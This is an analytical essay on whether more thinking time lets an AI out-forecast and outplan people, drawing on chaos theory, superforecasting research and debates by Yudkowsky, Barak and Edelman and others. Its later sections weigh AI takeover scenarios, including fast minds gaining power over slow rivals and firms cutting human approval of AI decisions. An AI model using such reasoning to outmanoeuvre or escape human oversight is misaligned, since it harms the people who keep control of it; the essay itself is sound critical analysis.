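Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested this fast growth in a detailed physical simulation. They ran it several times from starting conditions that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty about today's weather. They measured error using the square of the wind speed, so the error began a million times smaller than usual. Within 12 hours it had grown about a hundred thousandfold, which undid most of the improvement. This limit isn't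 yet forecasters' main problem because, according to Selz and Craig, the fast growth takes over only once the initial errors are about a tenth of their current size.

A recent experiment appears to contradict the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to forecast the weather of 2020 after the fact. They compared each forecast with what had happened, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. This cut the ten-day error by an average of 86% across 732 starting times. In a smaller set of longer runs, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed measurably better than ordinary ones until day 33.

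But Vonich and Hakim could find these starting conditions only because they knew the outcome. They leave open whether anyone could find them in time for a real forecast. The same starting conditions reduced another model's errors by at most 21%, so the adjustments also partly corrected GraphCast's own faults. And GraphCast may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Selz and Craig tested six AI weather models, including GraphCast, and none reproduced the fast growth of small errors in a physically realistic way.

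Some features of the weather are predictable much further ahead. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues that the two-week limit applies to the complete state of the atmosphere, while slow, large-scale patterns can be predicted further ahead. Weather statistics, such as average temperatures, are predictable over even longer periods. In January, for example, we can't tell whether it will rain in London on 10 July, but we can tell that it will probably be warmer than it is now.

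### How far ahead people can forecast

Nobody has measured a Lyapunov exponent for politics, so evidence about human affairs comes from checking people's forecasts. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research on which experts are good at their jobs. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Weather forecasters do the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, whereas an intelligence analyst may face a new problem each time and never find out.

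The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events, and found that specialists did no better than people who read newspapers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such forecasting is impossible because large historical developments are too complex. They asked how the 20th century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Their example shows how much can depend on something nobody could have foreseen. Tetlock's result alone doesn't show that better forecasts were impossible, because his experts may all have used poor methods.

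His later work, the Good Judgment Project, suggests that method matters, at least over shorter periods. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean missile launch before a certain date. The project graded these forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for each possible outcome, so lower scores are better. On a yes-or-no question, giving 80% to the correct answer scores 2 × 0.2² = 0.08, and giving 50% to each answer scores 0.5.

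| Forecasters | Brier score | Same score as always giving the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Other participants, first year | 0.37 | 57% |
| Best participants, first year | 0.25 | 65% |
| Best participants, second year | 0.07 | 81% |

Some of the first-year gap was probably luck, since these people were selected for their high scores. The second-year score is better evidence, although that year's questions may have been easier. According to *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, these "superforecasters" also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away.

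Accuracy fell with distance for both groups, but the superforecasters could look about three times as far ahead as the others with the same accuracy. In a chaotic system, tripling the horizon would require far more precise starting information. If the others' initial errors were a hundredth of the tolerable size, the superforecasters' would have to be a millionth of that size. The superforecasters had no such advantage in information, and they even did better than professional analysts who could read classified reports. Most of the other participants' errors on these questions therefore probably came from using what they knew poorly.

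The superforecaster Bill Flack had to estimate the chance that tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. Flack first checked whether polonium could still be detectable after so many years. Many people would then have asked only whether Israel had poisoned Arafat, but Flack also considered whether Arafat's Palestinian enemies might have done it, or whether somebody might have contaminated the body after his death. Each possibility made a positive test more likely. Tetlock describes this kind of analysis as slow and effortful, so a mind with more time could do more of it.

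### Does more reasoning make AI a better forecaster?

People disagree about how well AI forecasts human affairs. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made predictions about AI's use in forecasting and persuasion in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". A reply, "AI is Not Normal Technology", says these predictions have already been proved false or soon will be, though that judgement is itself partly a forecast.

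A model that forecasts better than people may do so because it has read more, rather than because it reasons for longer. To test whether longer reasoning helps, researchers would have to give one model the same questions at several levels of reasoning effort, then wait to see what happens. Questions about past events are a poor substitute, because the model may have seen the answers during training.

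Longer reasoning should help when a model has overlooked a relevant fact, as it helped Flack. It can't help predict a fair coin toss, and it may do harm if it leads the model to a confident answer. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who says 50% for each toss scores 0.5. Someone who says 90% scores 0.02 when right and 1.62 when wrong, an average of 0.82.

### Steering instead of predicting

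The pinball essay concludes that nobody can plan a consistently good strategy for something they can't predict. Several readers disagreed, and the essay's own account of professional players supports them. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, so the ball spends little time in the chaotic part of the board. One reader quoted Gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by fatigue, which a machine wouldn't have.

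Frequent correction can also keep a chaotic system under control. Suppose a device measures a pinball's position after every bounce and nudges the ball back to within a tenth of a millimetre of its intended path. The error grows to half a millimetre by the next bounce, and the device corrects it again. The ball can stay on course for thousands of bounces this way, but if the device stops, the ball is out of control within about four bounces.

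AI Impacts explains that a controller's corrections have to arrive faster than the errors grow, and that the controller must be able to influence whatever is causing the errors. Faster thinking helps the corrections arrive in time but doesn't give the controller that influence. For example, a machine that could calculate a hurricane's path every second would still need some way to change that path.

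### Preparing for surprises

A couple planning an outdoor wedding three months away can't find out whether it will rain. Suppose records show rain on 30% of days at that time of year, and rain without shelter would cost them £5,000. Their expected loss is £1,500, so a £600 marquee that would prevent the loss is worth hiring. They could also choose a venue with a large hall, which works in any weather, or keep some money in reserve. If the hire company allows late cancellation, they can book the marquee now and decide three days before the wedding, when the forecast is much more accurate.

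A reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* objected that people deal with the weather both by forecasting it and by finding ways to handle whatever comes. Relief agencies do both. Palmer says they used to wait for a disaster before sending supplies, because single forecasts were unreliable. Forecasters now run a model about 50 times from slightly different starting conditions and count how often the disaster occurs. The agencies set a threshold in advance and send supplies if the disaster's probability exceeds it. If sending supplies costs £1 million and would prevent £5 million of harm, the threshold should be 20%.

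Preparation matters most in a long plan, where surprises have many chances to occur. Suppose a hospital's move to a new building has 20 steps, each with a 5% chance of an unforeseen upset that ruins the move. The plan then has a 36% chance of success (0.95²⁰). If prepared responses deal with 80% of upsets, the risk per step falls to 1%, and the plan's chance of success rises to 82% (0.99²⁰).

| Share of upsets the hospital can handle | Risk per step | Chance that the move succeeds |
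|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 36% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 60% |
| 80% | 1% | 82% |
| 95% | 0.25% | 95% |

The planners can prepare for problems without predicting which one will happen, or even imagining each one separately. A spare ambulance is useful whether another one breaks down, gets stuck in traffic or has to answer an emergency call. Two free days at the end of the schedule can absorb delays that nobody thought of.

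### Why extra time adds few layers

Preparing a separate response to every possible course of events soon becomes impossible. If each step can turn out in b ways, a plan that looks d steps ahead has b^d branches. A model that prepares for three possible answers in each of five rounds has 243 cases to cover, as in the earlier example, and with twenty rounds it would have about 3.5 billion. A planner that thinks s times faster can examine s times as many branches in the same time, so the number of extra steps it can cover is

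ln(s) / ln(b).

| Outcomes per step | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
| 3 | 2.1 steps | 6.3 steps | 12.6 steps |
| 10 | 1 step | 3 steps | 6 steps |

Extra speed therefore has the same weakness as better measurement in a chaotic system, because each doubling of effort adds only a fixed amount of foresight.

A sensible planner doesn't examine every branch. In the hospital's move, each of the 20 steps either goes to plan or doesn't, which gives about a million possible sequences. But only 211 of them contain two upsets or fewer, and those account for 92% of the probability. Adding the sequences with three upsets raises this to 98%, but gives the planners 1,351 sequences to consider.

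Responses that bring the plan back on course save even more work. If a ward's move runs late and a spare crew makes up the time, the rest of the plan can continue as before. The planners then need perhaps five responses for each step, or 100 in total, instead of one for each sequence. If a rarer combination occurs, they can work out a new plan then. A fast thinker has an advantage in replanning, provided it notices the change in time.

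These methods still depend on the planners' list of upsets. With more time, the planners can study how other hospitals' moves went wrong and ask staff in every department what worries them. This might raise the share of upsets they can handle from 80% to 95%, which would raise the chance of success from 82% to 95%. More study won't help them list an upset that has left no trace in anything they can read or ask about.

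### How much room is left above people?

Some writers think that unpredictability sharply limits the value of intelligence. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher whom Sotala quotes, says that beyond a certain time frame, "further computational power doesn't help you". Sotala accepts that the limits are real and that no AI could make a single plan covering every possibility. But he replies that people may be far from those limits, so an AI could still forecast much better than they do. It could also revise its plans as events unfold, much as a strong chess player wins without working out the whole game at the start.

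Part of his evidence is how few factors people consider. Klein found that their mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six changes of state. One professor used three factors (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to predict quite accurately how Poland's economy would change as the country gave up socialism. Less expert people named only two factors and built no simulation. But the professor expected unemployment to rise faster than it did, because he hadn't considered that the government might hesitate to close unproductive factories.

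Sotala mostly has in mind an AI with a larger working memory rather than more time to think, but time can partly make up for a small memory. Suppose a planner lists ten factors and studies how each pair might interact. There are 45 pairs, so at ten minutes each a person needs seven and a half hours, while an AI that thinks 100 times faster needs four and a half minutes. The AI would probably have noticed the Polish government's caution if it had put the government on its list.

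Sotala concludes that, in practice, the limits of prediction hardly restrict what AI could do, but his evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The superforecasters he cites were people, so their results show that the average forecaster can be beaten, but not by how much an AI could beat the best. They also forecast events months ahead, and the record for longer periods is much worse.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) partly agrees with Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who argue that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence may bring smaller gains where events are chaotic. But it says that people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable,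 and that intelligence gives some advantage even in chaos.

Whether extra thinking would help depends on why people miss an event:

| What people fail to predict | Why | Would more thinking help? |
|---|---|---|
| Rain on a particular day in three months | Tiny errors grow too large within weeks | No, beyond the usual odds for the season |
| A person's exact thoughts tomorrow | Some brain activity may amplify tiny differences in under a second | No, though habits stay predictable |
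| The day of an earthquake | Nobody can measure conditions inside the fault well enough | Not much without better measurements |
| A share price next month | Traders act on any pattern they find, which removes it | Only until others find the same pattern |
| The slow rise in Polish unemployment | The forecaster left out the government's caution | Yes |
| Other ways polonium could reach a body | Most people consider only the obvious explanation | Yes |

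Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner have no evidence that superforecasters could have foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001. But once the attacks had happened, a good forecaster could have estimated how likely the United States was to threaten Afghanistan's Taliban government, and how likely the Taliban were to hand over Osama bin Laden. So a planner who missed the attacks could still have prepared for much of what followed.

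A planner may not know in advance which kind of event it faces. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) argues that no algorithm can, in general, calculate the limit of its own foresight. But a planner can keep a record of its forecasts. If its past forecasts of prices six months ahead were no better after a week of study than after an hour, then next time it should stop after an hour and spend the rest of the week building reserves and finding alternative suppliers.

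## Would more planning time let an AI beat human rivals?

A human-level AI with far more planning time would probably beat people relying only on their own thinking. But its rivals would more likely be companies and governments with thousands of staff and their own AI tools. Its advantage over them would depend on how much human decision-making still slows them down and whether an early lead can be decisive.

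### Half a billion years in three days

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), humanity plays the role of the fast mind. Stars begin to flicker, one each second, and over a month and a half they transmit about four million bits, which turn out to encode a picture of another universe. The next picture comes ten years later. People have an average IQ of 140 on today's scale, and they spend each decade analysing the latest picture. By the fifth picture, their theory of the other universe's physics predicts almost exactly what they will see.

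The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright. People study them, work out how to influence them and eventually gain power over their world. This takes half a billion human years, which is three days for the senders, counted from when they start trying to talk.

Those figures imply a speed-up of about 60 billion. Three days would give the fast side about 82 years at a speed-up of 10,000, and 4.6 years at 560, the highest speed-up in the earlier estimate for a 2026 model.

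The people in the story are also cleverer than the senders, and a hundred million of them take turns working on the plan. The senders never suspect anything, so they never change what they are doing. The story therefore can't show how much extra time alone would help against an alert rival of equal ability.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. In theory, each new bit of information can be expected to rule out up to half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 ideal yes-or-no facts could single out one possibility in about a million. A planner with years to study a rival's published accounts might learn much more from them than an analyst with an afternoon.

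But Yudkowsky adds that a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. If a rival's board will choose its next market by a close vote tomorrow, studying last year's accounts may not help anyone predict the result, however long they spend. A reader at Overcoming Bias also pointed out that the people in the story could analyse the pictures only because they had grown up with rich experience of their own world.

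### Is one large advantage enough?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Its online companion, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, calculates how fast a machine might think. Transistors can switch at least a billion times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Suppose a machine needs 1,000 transistor steps, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike. It would still be faster by a factor of

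10⁹ / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000.

The companion presents this calculation as an illustration of what physics allows. It leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire, though according to the companion that would probably not take many more than a thousand further steps. The calculation also doesn't describe today's language models, which need far more steps for each token.

The companion also argues that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, and gives the Spanish conquistadors as an example of a small advantage that won a great deal. But Cortés defeated the Aztecs with the help of steel weapons, many thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic. His example shows that a small group can beat a much larger one if it has advantages the other side can't quickly copy, but it is weak evidence about planning time.

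Another page of the companion, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, concedes that waiting for results would slow even very fast minds, but says that good preparation can replace many tests. Software engineers release a program and fix it later, while space probe designers work hard to get the probe right before launch. A planner can also take its ten best guesses about the world and build something that works whichever of them is true.

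The same page cites the Human Genome Project as an example of clever people removing delays. It finished two years (13%) ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and $300 million (10%) under its $3 billion budget. These savings are modest, but people thinking at ordinary speed achieved them.

The space probe is a better example of what long preparation can do. But its designers know the relevant physics, which stays the same whatever they build. A company preparing to enter a market has to allow for competitors who may cut their prices as soon as they hear of its plans.

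*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that the book offers little evidence for its conclusion. The argument about speed has the same weakness, since it combines a hardware calculation with historical analogies.

### A human chief executive with AI advisers

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) assume that AI will far surpass people in many fields but doubt that it would be much better at long-term planning. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other with an AI in every role. They expect the AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over the human one.

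An AI adviser has to give a reason that people can check. If it proposes selling a product at a loss to gain market share, for instance, the chief executive can see whether market share rises. An AI chief executive would have a special advantage only if its best strategies had no such short explanation. A chess computer, for example, may sacrifice its queen because it has calculated a response to every possible sequence of replies. A firm following such a strategy would have to trust the AI for years before seeing any benefit.

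Barak and Edelman think these strategies are much less useful outside games because, as in weather forecasting, sophisticated forecasts lose their advantage over simple rules as they extend further into the future. They expect AI to be most valuable for work that people can judge as soon as it is finished, such as a program or a bridge design.

They also point out that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Discovering quantum mechanics took thousands of years, yet undergraduates can learn it. A human-led firm could likewise use an AI's discoveries once the AI had explained them.

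Checking still takes time. A model writing 50 tokens a second produces about 3.2 million words a day, while a manager who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000. The manager would have to rely on summaries, or on other AIs to check the rest.

Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and chess engines consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and the jump in engine strength that followed. They presume that a person would no longer add anything. The same could become true of chief executives if running a firm is enough like chess.

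### What leaders' test scores show

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing more information led to much better strategy, firms and countries would choose leaders with exceptional test scores. The Swedish data mentioned earlier come from the army's entrance tests for men.

| Occupation | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
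| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 |

Chief executives of large firms score close to lawyers, and far below the top 0.1% (about three standard deviations above average). But chief executives of larger firms score higher, which suggests that ability helps somewhat in doing the job or getting it. Business Insider's *Why the CEO isn't necessarily the smartest person in the room* reports that a review led by the psychologist Timothy Judge, covering many studies, found a fairly weak link between intelligence and leadership.

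Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of the essay that business acumen and military genius clearly exist. She thought IQ stops being a useful measure among very able people because their strengths differ. Barak answered that success also depends on how well a leader suits the situation, citing Steve Jobs, who succeeded at Apple but failed at NeXT. Kosoy replied that the same could be said of mathematicians, and that a large enough gap in talent can still produce very one-sided results.

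*Isn't intelligence overrated?*, from the book's companion, gives a similar answer. It defines intelligence as everything that separates human brains from mouse brains, including charisma. This definition makes the Swedish scores less relevant, but an advantage in intelligence of this kind is also much broader than extra time to think.

The scores compare people of different ability who had about the same amount of time, so they can't show how much better one chief executive would decide with a hundred times as long to think. An executive who normally spends two days assessing an acquisition might find serious problems if given two months, even if a cleverer executive would find no more than the first did in two days.

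### Does chaos make long plans useless?

Kosoy also thought the essay misapplied chaos theory. In a system with a limited range of states, such as the weather, the effects of the starting conditions eventually disappear. But technology and wealth can keep growing for a very long time, so early decisions may have lasting effects. Barak replied that the predictable part of such growth follows simple rules, which a complex model can't improve on much, and that the rest is noise in the long run.

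His reply applies better to forecasting growth than to causing it. Suppose one firm grows by 7% a year and another grows by 10% because it makes slightly better decisions each month. After 20 years, the first is 3.9 times its original size and the second is 6.7 times. The second firm didn't need a 20-year forecast to get ahead. But AI advisers could help a human-led firm make the same monthly decisions.

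Barak agreed that a person with ten times the memory and ten times the speed could do more. But he said the fair comparison is with people whose AI tools already do the work that requires memory and speed. Kosoy doubted that someone with such tools is equivalent to a faster person, partly because people often struggle to specify exactly what a tool should do.

People might also be unable to trust their tools. *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a forum post, discusses Vitalik Buterin's criticism of a scenario in which AI kills most people. Buterin's objections rely largely on defensive technology, but the post argues that in this scenario AI would supply all of that technology and the best AIs would be working together. If so, the human-led side would lack the independent help that Barak and Edelman assume.

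### Can one step ahead win everything?

Another reader of Barak and Edelman's essay argued that a planner may need to be only one step ahead to win the whole prize. For example, an army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy might gain a major advantage. Similarly, a firm that bids £1 more than its rival in an auction gets the entire contract.

A small planning advantage is decisive only if one early win makes later ones much easier or stops the rival from competing. Suppose extra thinking gives a firm a 55% chance of winning each of 100 equal contracts. The firm has about an 82% chance of winning more than half of them, but its rival will probably still win around 45. If the firm has to win ten contests in a row to dominate the market, its chance is only 0.25% (0.55¹⁰). Even with a 90% chance of winning each contest, it would succeed only 35% of the time.

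IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that building superintelligent AI a week before China would not by itself guarantee the United States supremacy. The outcome depends on the gap in capabilities, and China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI always stays nearly as good as the United States'.

A commenter on Barak and Edelman's site objected that they would have to show that no complex strategy works, because an AI needs to find only one that does. That is a fair criticism of their confident title. But the AI would also have to recognise the right strategy before trying it, and a failed attempt could cost it money or warn its rivals.

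### What recent results change

In 2022, Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had worked well only in games and other simple settings. They expected it to have trouble with long tasks, because a system that hits a dead end never learns whether the rest of its strategy was good. If each step has a 5% chance of being a dead end, only about one attempt in 170 gets through 100 steps.

That premise is weaker now, because reinforcement learning has since helped train models to reason at length, and ByteDance Seed's agents made good use of twelve-hour runs in 2026. But those agents had feedback from a grader, and METR found that models did worse when judgement mattered. A ten-year company strategy has no such grader and depends heavily on judgement, so the results hardly test Barak and Edelman's main claim.

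The speeds on sale in 2026 are also far below what Yudkowsky's argument assumes.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* suggests a way to make such disputes more concrete. Researchers would choose a specific technology and state how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machines they control. They would then estimate how long the AIs would need to develop it. For the dispute about planning, they could vary only the speed and estimate how much sooner the AIs would finish.

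### One fast planner against an organisation

Under the earlier estimate's middle assumptions, a model writing 50 tokens a second does about 210 times as much thinking in a week as one person. A company with 10,000 employees does nearly 50 times as much thinking as the model, but most of that thinking goes to other work. Employees must also spend time sharing what they know, and a group of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs who might need to talk.

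A single planner can work from one record of the whole plan, as far as its memory allows. It doesn't have to schedule meetings, and it has no departments competing for the budget. If it changes a product's launch date, it can immediately revise the advertising and the orders for parts.

The organisation has information that the planner lacks. A shop assistant may know that customers return a bottle because the lid leaks, months before anyone writes this in a report. The organisation can also learn by trial and error. With 500 shops, it can try ten window displays in 50 shops each and keep the one that sells most, even if nobody understands why it works. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that a system can become good at solving problems only through slow, difficult contact with the real world, which an established organisation has every day.

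An organisation also has people who will act on its decisions. Patel argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that power comes mainly from the authority and trust that make others cooperate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him. Patel expects automated firms to beat their competitors in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink everyone else.

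A reader replied that thousands of copies of one AI could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's social skill and cooperate more closely than people do. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI no cleverer than people could defeat humanity by quickly rivalling it in population and resources. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, expects superintelligent systems to run hundreds of times faster than humans and to form larger, more effective groups. Much of the advantage in these arguments comes from numbers and coordination, so they don't show that one fast planner would win.

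### When the organisation has AI too

An example with invented numbers shows how much of the time advantage remains when both sides use AI. A firm repeatedly chooses a strategy, tries it and waits 30 days to see how customers respond. People need 20 days to think through each new strategy and another 10 days to approve it. An AI does the same thinking 210 times faster.

| Who decides | Thinking | Approval | Waiting for customers | Rounds per year |
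|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 20 days | 10 days | 30 days | 6.1 |
| People with an AI adviser | 0.1 days | 10 days | 30 days | 9.1 |
| People with an AI adviser and quick approval | 0.1 days | 1 day | 30 days | 11.7 |
| AI alone | 0.1 days | None | 30 days | 12.1 |

The all-AI firm completes twice as many rounds as the firm without AI, but only 3% more than the firm with an AI adviser and quick approval. Human approval slows a firm much more when results arrive quickly. If customers respond in one day, the all-AI firm needs 1.1 days for each round, while a firm that takes ten days to approve a strategy needs 11.1 days.

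The example assumes that approval only adds delay. In practice, the people reviewing a strategy may stop it if it's bad, or know something the AI has missed. They may also reject a good strategy because they don't understand it.

### Rivals who respond

Unlike the weather, a competitor can make a plan fail on purpose. A goalkeeper who studies a footballer's past penalties may learn that she usually shoots to the left. Once she notices him diving that way, she can start shooting to the right. If she chooses her side by tossing a coin, he will guess correctly only half the time, however long he studies her.

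Few companies make decisions at random, so a fast planner could often profit from their habits. It could also prepare for many possible responses, although each further round of moves and replies multiplies the number of cases. It would do better with strategies that work against most responses, such as lowering its costs, than with one that needs a competitor to make a particular mistake.

A large and visible lead may provoke rivals to respond. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thinks countries expecting a rival to overtake them with superintelligent AI might consider preventive action, including war. He also expects competition to force countries and companies to use such AI themselves or lose. A firm that keeps losing because its approvals take ten days could catch up by cutting them to one day or letting its own AI decide, but its managers would have less control.
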